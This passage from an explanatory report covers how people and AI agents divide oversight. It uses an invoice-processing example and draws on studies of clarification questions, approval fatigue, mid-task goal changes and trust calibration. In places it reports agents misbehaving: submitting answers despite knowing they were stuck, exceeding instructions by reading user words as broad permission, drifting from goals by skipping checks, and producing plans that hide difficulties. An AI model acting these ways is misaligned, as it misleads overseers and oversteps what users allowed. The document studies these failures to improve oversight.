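The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude often did detect it, but in 45% of its failures to follow what the task required, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of confidence would not have been enough in those cases, because the agent had already expressed doubt and didn't act on it. The table describes agents from early 2026. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

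These tasks also show why an agent can't ask everything at the start. With only the task description, Claude found 11% of the gaps in the queries, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent therefore has to explore before it can ask good questions, but the answers become less valuable in the meantime. It can avoid this problem by exploring before it commits to anything. If all the invoice files are available at the start, the agent can open one from each batch before it processes any. It would then see the two dates and learn that the second half of the job consists of scans.

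Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. Each question about a real gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. A further reward at the end of the task grew with the share of gaps found. If p is the chance that a question is about a real gap, the points for asking it are positive on average when:

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.25

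The reward thus penalises interruptions only lightly, since it favours asking even when up to three in four questions miss. The final reward lowers the threshold for asking further. After training on 120 tasks, the model had higher precision and recall on 30 unseen tasks and completed more of them. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code, and vice versa.

The researchers take this transfer as evidence that the model learned to recognise doubts it can't resolve alone, but it may have learned something narrower. Every training task contained at least three gaps, so the model never saw a job where it should ask nothing. Most of the invoice batches need no questions.

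### Who stops the work in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on real use. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programming. Its researchers had Claude sort 500,000 occasions when the agent finished a stretch of work and 500,000 when a user interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
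|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
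| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupted the agent to provide information or a correction, which accounted for nearly a third of interruptions. The agent probably should have asked first in some of these cases. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as some awareness of uncertainty, but warns that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

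Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action that could change something. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops) among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

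The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data more cautiously, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without an interruption. Anthropic lists other possible causes of the increase. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The data also come from one company's product, and Claude classified them.

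Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works. An analyst who watches the agent draft entries sees nothing go wrong when it misreads a total. Watching and stepping in works less well for the scans than for code, so the agent's own questions and checks matter more.

### Approval fatigue

A request for approval differs from a question. The agent has already chosen an action, and the person only has to say yes or no. Such a request prevents harm only if the person spots the problem, so its value is:

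chance that the action is harmful × cost of the harm × chance that the person notices

The last factor falls as people are asked more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure was 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

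If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. The August article reports better evidence of inattention from an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

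On those figures, a request late in a long session is less than a third as useful as an early one with the same risk. Each request therefore uses up some of the person's patience and makes them less attentive to the next. But fatigue is only part of the problem, because even early in the session about 83% of the testers let the dangerous command through. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own.

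Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in its product. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and its earlier article is more guarded. In the tests reported there, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, typically because it took the user's words as permission for more than the user meant. Anthropic wrote that auto mode improves on having no checks but doesn't replace human review where the stakes are high, and that it may be a step backwards for someone who reviews each action with care. The experiment shows that few people review this carefully when requests come one after another.

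### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm goes beyond tired people approving requests without care, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument has three steps. First, an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anybody can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Second, people who hand over a task practise it less and lose the skill needed to catch mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Third, developers may train the next version of the agent on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training rewards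 confident summaries and plans that obscure difficulties, which makes the next reviewer's job harder.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and its three steps are not equally well supported. The first fits the results on approvals. Mitchell and colleagues support the second with older research into automation, people's own reports, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence does not show that a year of supervising agents makes an analyst worse at reading invoices. They call the third step a potential feedback loop, and it depends on developers using approvals as a measure of success without checking them.

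Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the person has to keep track of a whole plan while it runs. They also respond to the claim that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that using an explanation takes attention and skill, which are the capacities that are declining.

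Anthropic's February data seem to support the first objection, because experienced users interrupted more often. The two sides disagree about what that shows. An interruption proves that someone was watching at that moment, but nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to stop. The 39% rejection rate for plans has the same weakness. It shows that people engage with a plan, but most people in the experiment by He and colleagues also trusted flawed plans that looked plausible.

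### Fewer requests in better places

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also sees problems with requiring approval for every action. It notes that attackers could deliberately tire reviewers out with requests, and lists other forms of oversight: reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out, letting people change a proposed action, flagging steps that can't be undone, having the agent report its uncertainty, and redirecting it during the task. Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent can present a logical unit of work once it is finished, so that the person can compare related actions. They also suggest measures that don't depend on the reviewer's alertness, such as scheduling breaks, rotating reviewers, and planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether the reviewer catches them.

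The invoice pair can do most of this without special software. The agent drafts entries without posting them, so it doesn't need to ask for approval 400 times. It explores the files first and asks about the two dates before batch 1, when the answer is most useful. At batch 21 it asks who should read the scans. The analyst reviews drafts a batch at a time and keeps a separate, slower check for posting payments.

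Smaller doubts can wait for a break between batches. If the agent has three questions and each answer would save three minutes, no single question justifies a five-minute interruption, but asking all three at once would save nine minutes of work. The agent should list the questions separately, since Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was packing several into one.

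If the analyst keeps the agent's drafts for some of the scans and checks them, a colleague could add a few drafts with totals known to be wrong. An analyst who approves two of these in an afternoon has good reason to take a break or hand over the checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to measure performance. The analyst should know in advance that errors will be planted and be the first to see the results.

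## Re-planning when the goal changes during the work

After batch 28, the finance manager decides to close the accounts early, and the analyst moves the cut-off date five days back. The agent can sort the remaining 120 invoices by the new date as soon as it is told. The 280 finished invoices are harder to handle because some are now in the wrong accounting period. The pair have to re-plan, which means changing the remaining steps to fit the new goal and undoing finished ones where needed.

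### Kinds of change

| Change | Invoice example | Effect on the finished entries |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The analyst also wants each supplier's tax number | Correct but incomplete |
| Revision | The analyst moves the cut-off date | Some are now wrong |
| Retraction | The analyst no longer needs supplier names checked against a register | Still correct, with some wasted work |
| Discovery | The agent finds that batch 33 is missing, or that some invoices have no date | Usually still correct, but the rest of the job needs a decision |
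| Goal drift | The agent starts to favour speed over putting invoices in the right period | Unknown until somebody compares them with the goal |

Additions, revisions and retractions come from the user, while discoveries come from the agent. An agent that discovers the goal is impossible or rests on a false assumption must say so, but the user decides the new goal. The user can settle some cases beforehand with a conditional instruction, such as "if an invoice has no delivery date, use the issue date". *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions of this kind in its tests of web agents. In one example, a user wants a daytime flight but will accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent has to look up the prices to find out which condition applies. In one failed run, an agent worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but still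 chose the more expensive one.

Goal drift is a change in what the agent pursues that nobody asked for or announced. For example, an agent might start skipping date checks to finish sooner, even though the analyst has changed nothing. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that is easy to confuse with this one, "intent drift", in which wishes that the user has replaced or withdrawn continue to influence the agent. An agent with intent drift keeps its original goal, for example by still sorting by the old date after the analyst has changed the goal. The paper's experiments measure only intent drift, so they don't show how often agents abandon a goal that stays the same. The analyst can look for both problems by comparing a few recent entries with the current goal.

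### Interrupting an agent partway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured how well agents respond when a user's request changes mid-task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, a language model wrote a first request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and a later message that corrected it. The researchers ran the agent on the first request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through.

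The table shows the share of tasks that ended with the right result for the final goal. The figures in brackets are for runs that never received the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
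| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. Ten actions after an addition, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks, Sonnet 40% and Haiku 33%. After 30 actions, the figures were 55%, 44% and 38%.

Missing the message hurt performance most after a revision, because the agent was working with a wrong value. After a retraction, an agent that kept following the dropped condition could sometimes reach the right answer. Opus succeeded in 30% of these tasks without the message, which suggests that some of the messages were less essential than the researchers intended.

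Interruptions reduced efficiency mainly by making the agents write more text. When a run failed both with and without an added requirement, the requirement increased Haiku's output by an average of 2,624 tokens, Sonnet's by 1,128 and Opus's by 351. When both runs succeeded, output barely rose for any model and often fell. In four tasks that Sonnet had completed without the added requirement, it took about 22 more actions and used 8,584 more tokens after receiving it, and then failed. A sudden increase in output after a change may therefore be a sign that the agent is stuck.

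In a typical failure on a map site, the user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to a university, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The failing agent noted the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so it compared the wrong routes. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and had the site recalculate both routes before it answered. An invoice agent could fail in the same way by acknowledging the new cut-off date but leaving the old one in its sorting filter.

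Zou and colleagues did not test agents that had the complete goal from the start, so their results can't separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task. They also treated the messages as extra information that leaves existing progress valid. InterruptBench therefore tests whether agents act on new information, but provides little evidence of how well they undo finished work. All six models tested date from 2025.

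### Results from newer models

The DynaRev tests, published in October 2026, used five models from 2026 and 181 web tasks. Zhang and colleagues delivered each change when the agent reached a particular stage, such as finishing its first search. Agents reached the first such stage 57% of the way through on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. A change at a fixed 60%, as in InterruptBench, can therefore reach agents at very different stages of the work.

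Success on DynaRev ranged from 28% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 43% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These figures are not directly comparable with those from InterruptBench, because the tasks differ and many DynaRev tasks contain several changes. A task also counted as a success only if the agent met all its requirements, which averaged seven. The models met 60% to 74% of the individual requirements.

Much of the difficulty came from the tasks themselves. For 30 tasks where the changes only added requirements, the researchers also tested the agents with all the requirements given at the start. Giving them in stages instead raised the score in 32% of cases, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in the rest, but it usually took more steps.

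The loss was much larger in the IntentFlux tests, which also include replaced and withdrawn wishes. Zhang and colleagues tested eight recent models on 125 tasks. The models completely solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when given the final task directly, but only between 18% and 26% when the same tasks emerged from conversations with the most obsolete information. The length of the conversation explains little of this drop. The average score was 0.78 for the direct version, 0.73 for a conversation with no changes, and 0.47 for an equally long conversation with changes.

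Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated the kinds of change. In their simulated conversations, the user revealed details gradually, revised a value, or switched to a related task that reused some of the same details. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with each kind of change occurring twice:

| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
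| Complete task at the start | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Values revised | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 88% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three kinds | 81% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

When the user revised a value, GPT-5.5's scores fell by at most four points, and its software score rose, although that test had only 50 tasks. Switching tasks lowered scores in maths and database queries more than revising a value did. An older model, GPT-5.1, correctly identified what the user currently wanted 96% to 98% of the time after revisions and 82% to 89% of the time after task switches.

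IntentFlux may have produced larger losses because its conversations mix several kinds of change over many more turns. Changing the cut-off date revises only one value, which is easier for the agent. But Tack and colleagues scored only the final answer, and their agents had no finished entries to correct. An agent may remember the new date and still leave the old periods in entries it has already finished.

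### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models can perform worse when a user gives instructions gradually, even if the user's goal never changes. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn to 15 models, the newest of them from 2025. The models performed 39% worse on average than when they got the same information all at once. When the researchers gave them all the pieces in one list, performance was 95% of the level reached with the original instructions, so the rewording introduced by splitting them wasn't the main cause.

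Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Performance in the models' best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models tended to give a complete answer too early, assuming the missing details, and then relied on that answer when new details arrived. An invoice agent that assumes a cut-off date before the analyst gives one could make the same mistake.

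### Restating the whole goal

The obvious remedy is to state the complete current goal again after a change. Five results bear on this:

- When Laban and colleagues repeated every piece of the instruction at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, against 93% for the complete instruction at the start.
- When Tack and colleagues repeated the full current goal at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%. With the complete task at the start it was 80%.
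- In the DynaRev tests, combining all the instructions into one raised the share of requirements met from 65% to 72%, and the agent needed fewer steps.
- In the IntentFlux tests, a second program that kept a list of the active requirements raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. Supplying the exact final goal raised it to 0.55, still well short of the 0.78 for giving the task directly.
- Two tools that shortened the conversation history scored 0.35 and 0.39 in the same tests, about the same as no tool at all.

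A summary can retain both the old date and the new one without making clear which applies. A restatement should present only the current value as an instruction. A simple recap can be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference between their full system and simpler recaps that used as many model calls and tokens.

Laban and colleagues call their final recap unrealistic because a system can't know which turn of a conversation will be the last. The analyst and agent working on the invoices don't have this problem, because the analyst knows when the date has changed and can have the agent restate the goal before it handles another invoice.

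### When the user doesn't announce the change

Restating the goal helps only if someone has noticed that it changed. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who change their minds without fully saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider. Each question also uses up some of the users' limited patience.

On retail customer-service tasks, an agent that never asked questions succeeded after 33% of these changes, while agents that asked succeeded after 46% to 62%, depending on the method of asking. On web shopping tasks, where a mistaken search changes no records, success rates were 46% without questions and 41% to 53% with them. This fits the general case for asking when a wrong action has serious consequences. However, agents that asked still often failed, and results on airline tasks varied too much between runs to show a clear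 benefit.

The researchers also examined 16,596 sessions on a commercial agent platform. Among sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what they had communicated. These sessions used more tool calls and received lower scores. The figure includes vague and mistaken requests as well as changes of mind, so it does not measure how often goals change. For the invoices, asking "Is 31 March still the cut-off?" between batches would catch an unannounced change, but the question is worth asking only when there is some reason to expect one.

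### A procedure for the change

Suppose the cut-off date moves from 31 March to 26 March. The pair can handle the change in seven steps:

1. Pause at a safe point. The agent finishes batch 28 and stops before batch 29, so that no invoice has a half-written entry.
2. Restate the goal. The agent writes out the whole instruction with 26 March as the cut-off.
3. List what still holds. Suppliers, amounts and invoice dates don't depend on the cut-off. Accounting periods do, and so do any monthly totals calculated from them.
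4. Undo or mark the rest. The agent moves the affected drafts to April and marks the totals as out of date. It marks anything it can't safely undo for the analyst.
5. Plan the remainder. The agent changes the date in its sorting filter and adds a recalculation of the totals.
6. Confirm. The analyst checks the date, the list of moved invoices and the revised plan.
7. Resume. The agent starts batch 29, and the analyst checks a few entries from that batch and from a later one.

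The third step has to cover results that depend indirectly on the old goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that a conclusion drawn from an obsolete requirement can remain after the requirement is removed. If the agent deletes "31 March" from its instructions but keeps March's total, the old date still affects the accounts.

A good first response to a change is also weak evidence that the agent will meet the new requirement by the end. In the DynaRev tests, agents adjusted appropriately straight after a change about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 72% of changed requirements by the end when its first response was right and 70% when it was wrong. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was larger, 59% against 47%. The analyst should therefore check a later batch as well as batch 29.

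Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend preparing routines before a team needs them. Time pressure and stress, they argue, narrow people's attention, reduce the alternatives they consider and make them more committed to their first choice. One such routine is a "play", a predefined pattern of coordinated activity named after those in sports playbooks. They also suggest short meetings during the work to assess progress and re-plan. These recommendations come from a literature review and two expert workshops, so they are not experimental evidence that such routines work. Still, the pair could add these seven steps to their starting agreement, because an early close is a bad time to invent a procedure.

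### Repairing the plan or planning afresh

Plan repair keeps the existing plan and changes the parts that no longer work, while planning from scratch replaces it with a new plan built from the current situation. Researchers in automated planning use the term "plan stability" for how much of the old plan the new plan keeps. A simple measure of the difference between the two plans is the number of actions that appear in only one of them.

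Suppose 12 batches remain, and the plan for each has four actions: read the invoices, sort them by the cut-off date, draft the entries and run the checks. Changing the date replaces the sorting action in each batch, so 12 old actions disappear and 12 new ones appear, a difference of 24. The other 36 actions stay the same. The analyst has to review only the changes, and colleagues who have arranged their work around the old plan can mostly carry on.

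But the repaired plan may not be the best one. If the early close leaves time for only half of the remaining invoices, a minimal repair would process batches 29 to 34 and then stop. A fresh plan could first pick out every invoice dated up to 26 March, since those are the ones the early close needs.

Planning afresh doesn't require the pair to throw away finished work. A new plan can start from the 280 existing entries. The DynaRev tests illustrate the distinction, because the researchers varied the instructions, the conversation history and the state of the browser separately:

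| What happened at each change | Requirements met | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continued with the original messages | 65% | 50 |
| Agent continued with one combined instruction | 72% | 45 |
| History cleared, browser kept | 65% | 54 |
| History cleared, browser kept, combined instruction | 66% | 53 |
| History cleared and browser reset | 59% | 60 |
| History cleared and browser reset, combined instruction | 53% | 62 |

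Keeping the browser where it was and clarifying the goal worked best. Resetting the browser made the agent repeat searches and form-filling, sometimes until it ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and limited every run to 100 steps, including those that had to start again. The comparison therefore shows the effect of restarting under a fixed limit, and a restarted agent might do better with more steps.

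Restarting worked well in the web-research experiment by Li and colleagues, but that agent restarted because its finished answer was probably wrong. After a change of goal, much of the earlier work may still be right, so restarting could discard more of value.

### What the new cut-off date costs

Suppose that 70 of the 280 finished invoices, or one in four, have dates from 27 to 31 March. This share is higher than the one in ten assumed earlier for the remaining invoices because many of the suppliers already processed send their bills at the end of the month. Processing an invoice again or moving a draft to another period takes one minute, and checking an invoice's date takes 0.1 minutes. As before, finding and correcting a wrong period later takes five minutes.

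| Response | Work now | Wrong periods left | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the new date only from batch 29 | 0 min | 70 | 350 min |
| Redo all 280 invoices | 280 min | 0 | 0 min |
| Check 280 dates and move 70 drafts | 28 + 70 = 98 min | 0 | 0 min |

Checking and moving the drafts saves 182 minutes compared with redoing everything. The table is based on the assumption that both methods catch every affected invoice. If the date check missed seven of the 70, the total time would be 28 + 63 + 35 = 126 minutes, which is still less than half the time needed to redo them all.

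Let s be the share of finished items that the change affects. Repair is cheaper when:

cost of a check + s × cost of a correction < cost of redoing an item

With these figures, the condition becomes 0.1 + s < 1, so repair takes less time if the change affects fewer than 90% of the invoices. If each correction took three minutes because the agent also had to update linked records, the threshold would fall to 30%, or 84 invoices.

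Starting over is better than correcting the existing work when the change affects nearly everything, when corrections are slow, or when finding the affected items takes almost as long as redoing them. The last could happen if the agent had recorded only "March" or "April" for each invoice instead of the exact date, because somebody would then have to open all 280 files. Processing the invoices again doesn't recall payments that have already been posted, so the analyst has to reverse each one separately.

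The finished work may also have faults unrelated to the change. Eighty of the 280 invoices are scans. If the agent drafted these entries and nobody has checked them, about 24 will contain an error. Some of those errors may be in the date, so a search of the recorded dates would miss them. If 20 of the 70 affected invoices are scans, checking and moving them takes 8 + 20 = 28 minutes. Entering all 80 again by hand takes 80 minutes but reduces the expected number of wrong entries from 24 to 8. At the earlier figure of 40 minutes for each undetected error, the extra 52 minutes saves 640 minutes later. The analyst should therefore repair the digital entries and start again on the scans.

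## Checking whether people's trust has followed the change

By batch 29 the analyst has acknowledged the message about the scans and approved a new plan for the rest of the job, but neither act shows that they now trust the agent less on scans. The analyst may have dismissed the message out of habit, or approved the plan while still expecting 95% accuracy on every invoice. Finding out requires measuring trust or reliance, and the common measures can produce different results for the same person.

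### What each measure misses

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, collected three kinds of measure from each of 240 US adults working with a simulated AI assistant. For each item, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the right answer. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next item right, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they trusted the system.

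The table adapts these measures to the invoices and splits behaviour into two kinds:

| Measure | For the invoice analyst | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with "I trust the agent", from 1 to 5 | Whether the trust is too high, since a 4 can't be compared with 70% accuracy |
| Prediction | "How many of the next ten scans will the agent get right?" | Whether the analyst acts on the forecast |
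| Accepting or rejecting answers | Keeps or corrects each of the agent's drafts | Anything about drafts whose right answer nobody knows |
| Switching to manual | Takes back a batch of scans | The reason for the switch |

Researchers usually give a trust questionnaire once, at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, object that two people can report the same trust at the end even though one person's trust has been rising and the other's falling. Asking more often would show the difference, but it interrupts people who may be too busy to answer.

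Asking people whether their own trust is well calibrated doesn't help much either, because an analyst who hasn't noticed the scans would also say that it is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) reports a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system they had chosen. Those who trusted their system more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance. The survey had no independent record of that performance, so, as Rehman warns, it can't show whether anyone was right.

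Predictions are easier to check because they use the same scale as accuracy. If the analyst expects 95% of scans to be right and the agent gets 70% right, the analyst's trust is 25 points too high. The question has to specify the file type, or the analyst may answer with an average across file types. After batch 28, it also has to specify that "right" is judged by the new cut-off date.

Observing people's behaviour doesn't interrupt them, but behaviour can change for reasons other than trust. When Biswas and colleagues put belief in the assistant and self-confidence into one statistical model, ten more points of belief raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If the analyst takes back a batch, they may distrust the agent, feel more sure of themselves or have a free hour.

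### Why one reliance rate cannot show calibration

Suppose the analyst reviews the agent's drafts of all 200 scans, keeps 140 and redoes the other 60 by hand. The reliance rate is 70%, exactly the agent's accuracy, which looks like good calibration. But three very different analysts could produce it:

| Analyst | Right drafts kept, of 140 | Wrong drafts rejected, of 60 | Final entries right |
|---|---|---|---|
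| Spots every error | 140 | 60 | 194 |
| Keeps 70% at random | 98 | 18 | 152 |
| Keeps every wrong draft | 80 | 0 | 134 |

The last column assumes the analyst gets 90% of the redone invoices right. The analyst who chooses at random would have done better to ignore the agent and enter all 200 invoices by hand, which would have given 180 correct.

The share of right drafts that people keep therefore has to be reported separately from the share of wrong drafts they reject, much as Cohen and colleagues did for their visual puzzles.

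Both shares can be calculated only where the right answers are known, which for the invoice pair means checked samples and planted errors. They also measure how well the analyst sorts individual drafts. An analyst who takes back all the scans no longer relies on the agent for any of them. That would look like under-trust on a simple scale, but it is the better choice here.

### How trust moves with experience

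John Lee and Neville Moray (1992, 1994) studied changes in trust using a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run by hand or with three automatic controllers. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments. A fault affected trust over several trials. Lee modelled how trust and self-confidence changed over time. Together with each operator's individual bias, they accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. The individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so part of the model's fit comes from knowing who the operator was.

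Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This is a sensible use of their time, but it means an operator who trusts the automation too much collects less of the evidence that would lower that trust.

As Guo and Yang describe it, Lee and Moray's model calculates present trust from trust a moment earlier, task performance and any failures. Their own model keeps two running tallies, α for successes and β for failures:

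predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

after a success: α increases by w_s

after a failure: β increases by w_f

The weights w_s and w_f determine how much each kind of result counts for that person. The starting values of α and β set the person's initial trust and how firmly they hold it. If α and β both start at zero and both weights are 1, predicted trust is the share of results that were right.

Guo and Yang tested the model on records of 39 people who steered four simulated drones while the drones' detection system warned of threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers treated each person in turn as a newcomer and used data from the other 38 to set the model's starting assumptions. The model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than that of two earlier models, including Lee and Moray's. No single pattern fit everyone,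 and the researchers named three types: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

Most participants gave more weight to failures than to successes. But a failure can change trust more than a success even when both have equal weight. After 190 successes and 10 failures, another success raises the estimated success rate by about 0.02 percentage points, while another failure lowers it by about 0.47, nearly 20 times as much, because the failure is more surprising. So a sharp reaction to an error isn't in itself a sign of bias.

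Unequal weights have a lasting effect. If the agent's reliability is r, predicted trust eventually settles at:

r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

Trust settles at r, the agent's actual success rate, only when successes and failures have equal weight. In one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. An analyst with those weights would settle at 88% trust in an agent that gets 95% of digital files right. Because 88% is below the analyst's own success rate of 90%, they would do the digital files by hand and get ten fewer right. The same weights would make the analyst wary of scans, but only because they were already too wary of the agent's work in general.

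The model is of limited use at batch 21 because it assumes that the system's reliability stays constant and updates its estimate of trust only when a result arrives. A message such as "scans start here" therefore does not change its prediction unless somebody resets the tallies.

### How far beliefs move after feedback

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants used an assistant for three ten-item tasks in random order, and its reliability changed with the task. It got 30% of grammar questions right, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures.

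The researchers compared participants' reported beliefs with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. The rule requires knowing how firmly each person held their opening belief. To estimate this, the researchers asked what the person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer, then expressed the firmness as an equivalent number of earlier results. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. On a scale where 1 is a full update, the estimate was 0.52 in the main analysis and between 0.47 and 0.49 under other assumptions.

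Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For each extra ten points of belief at the end of one task, participants began the next about three points higher (four in a simpler model). Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That is fair in their experiment, where the researchers set each accuracy separately, but less so in ordinary life, where a system that does one job well is often decent at another. Digital invoices and scans are more alike than grammar and travel planning, so the analyst would probably carry over more belief than these participants did, which would be a mistake at batch 21.

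### The lag at batch 21

The analyst who pools all the agent's results leaves it 50 scans too many, because the 200 digital invoices outweigh the new evidence. Suppose the analyst's 95% estimate counts as S results when the scans begin. After n scans, the estimate is:

(0.95 × S + 0.70 × n) ÷ (S + n)

The estimate reaches 90% after n = S ÷ 4 scans, where S is the number of results the starting estimate counts for. Pooling gives S = 200, so n = 50. An analyst who tracks scans separately might still start at 95% but give that guess the weight of only ten results, in which case the estimate reaches 90% after two or three scans.

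| How the analyst forms the estimate | Scans before it falls to 90% | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pools all results | 50 | 10 |
| Pools all results but moves half as far | 133 | 27 |
| Pools all results but sees only one scan in five | 250, more than the job contains | 40 |
| Separate estimate for scans | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate estimate, moves half as far | 7 | 1.3 |

The second and fifth rows apply the average of about one half from Biswas and colleagues to the invoices. A report that moves half as far as the full update reaches 90% only when the full update would have reached 85%. The analyst in the third row saw every digital result, became comfortable and now checks one scan in five. All these figures are averages, and a run of early failures would shorten the lag.

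Keeping a separate estimate for scans matters far more than updating by the right amount. An analyst who underreacts but counts scans separately loses one or two invoices, while one who updates perfectly but pools scans with other invoices loses ten. The agent's status line can make it easier or harder to keep the estimates separate. After the first 20 scans, it could truthfully report 204 right out of 220 invoices (93%), which suggests that the analyst should carry on, or 14 right out of 20 scans (70%), which suggests that the analyst should take over.

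### Three different failures behind the same lag

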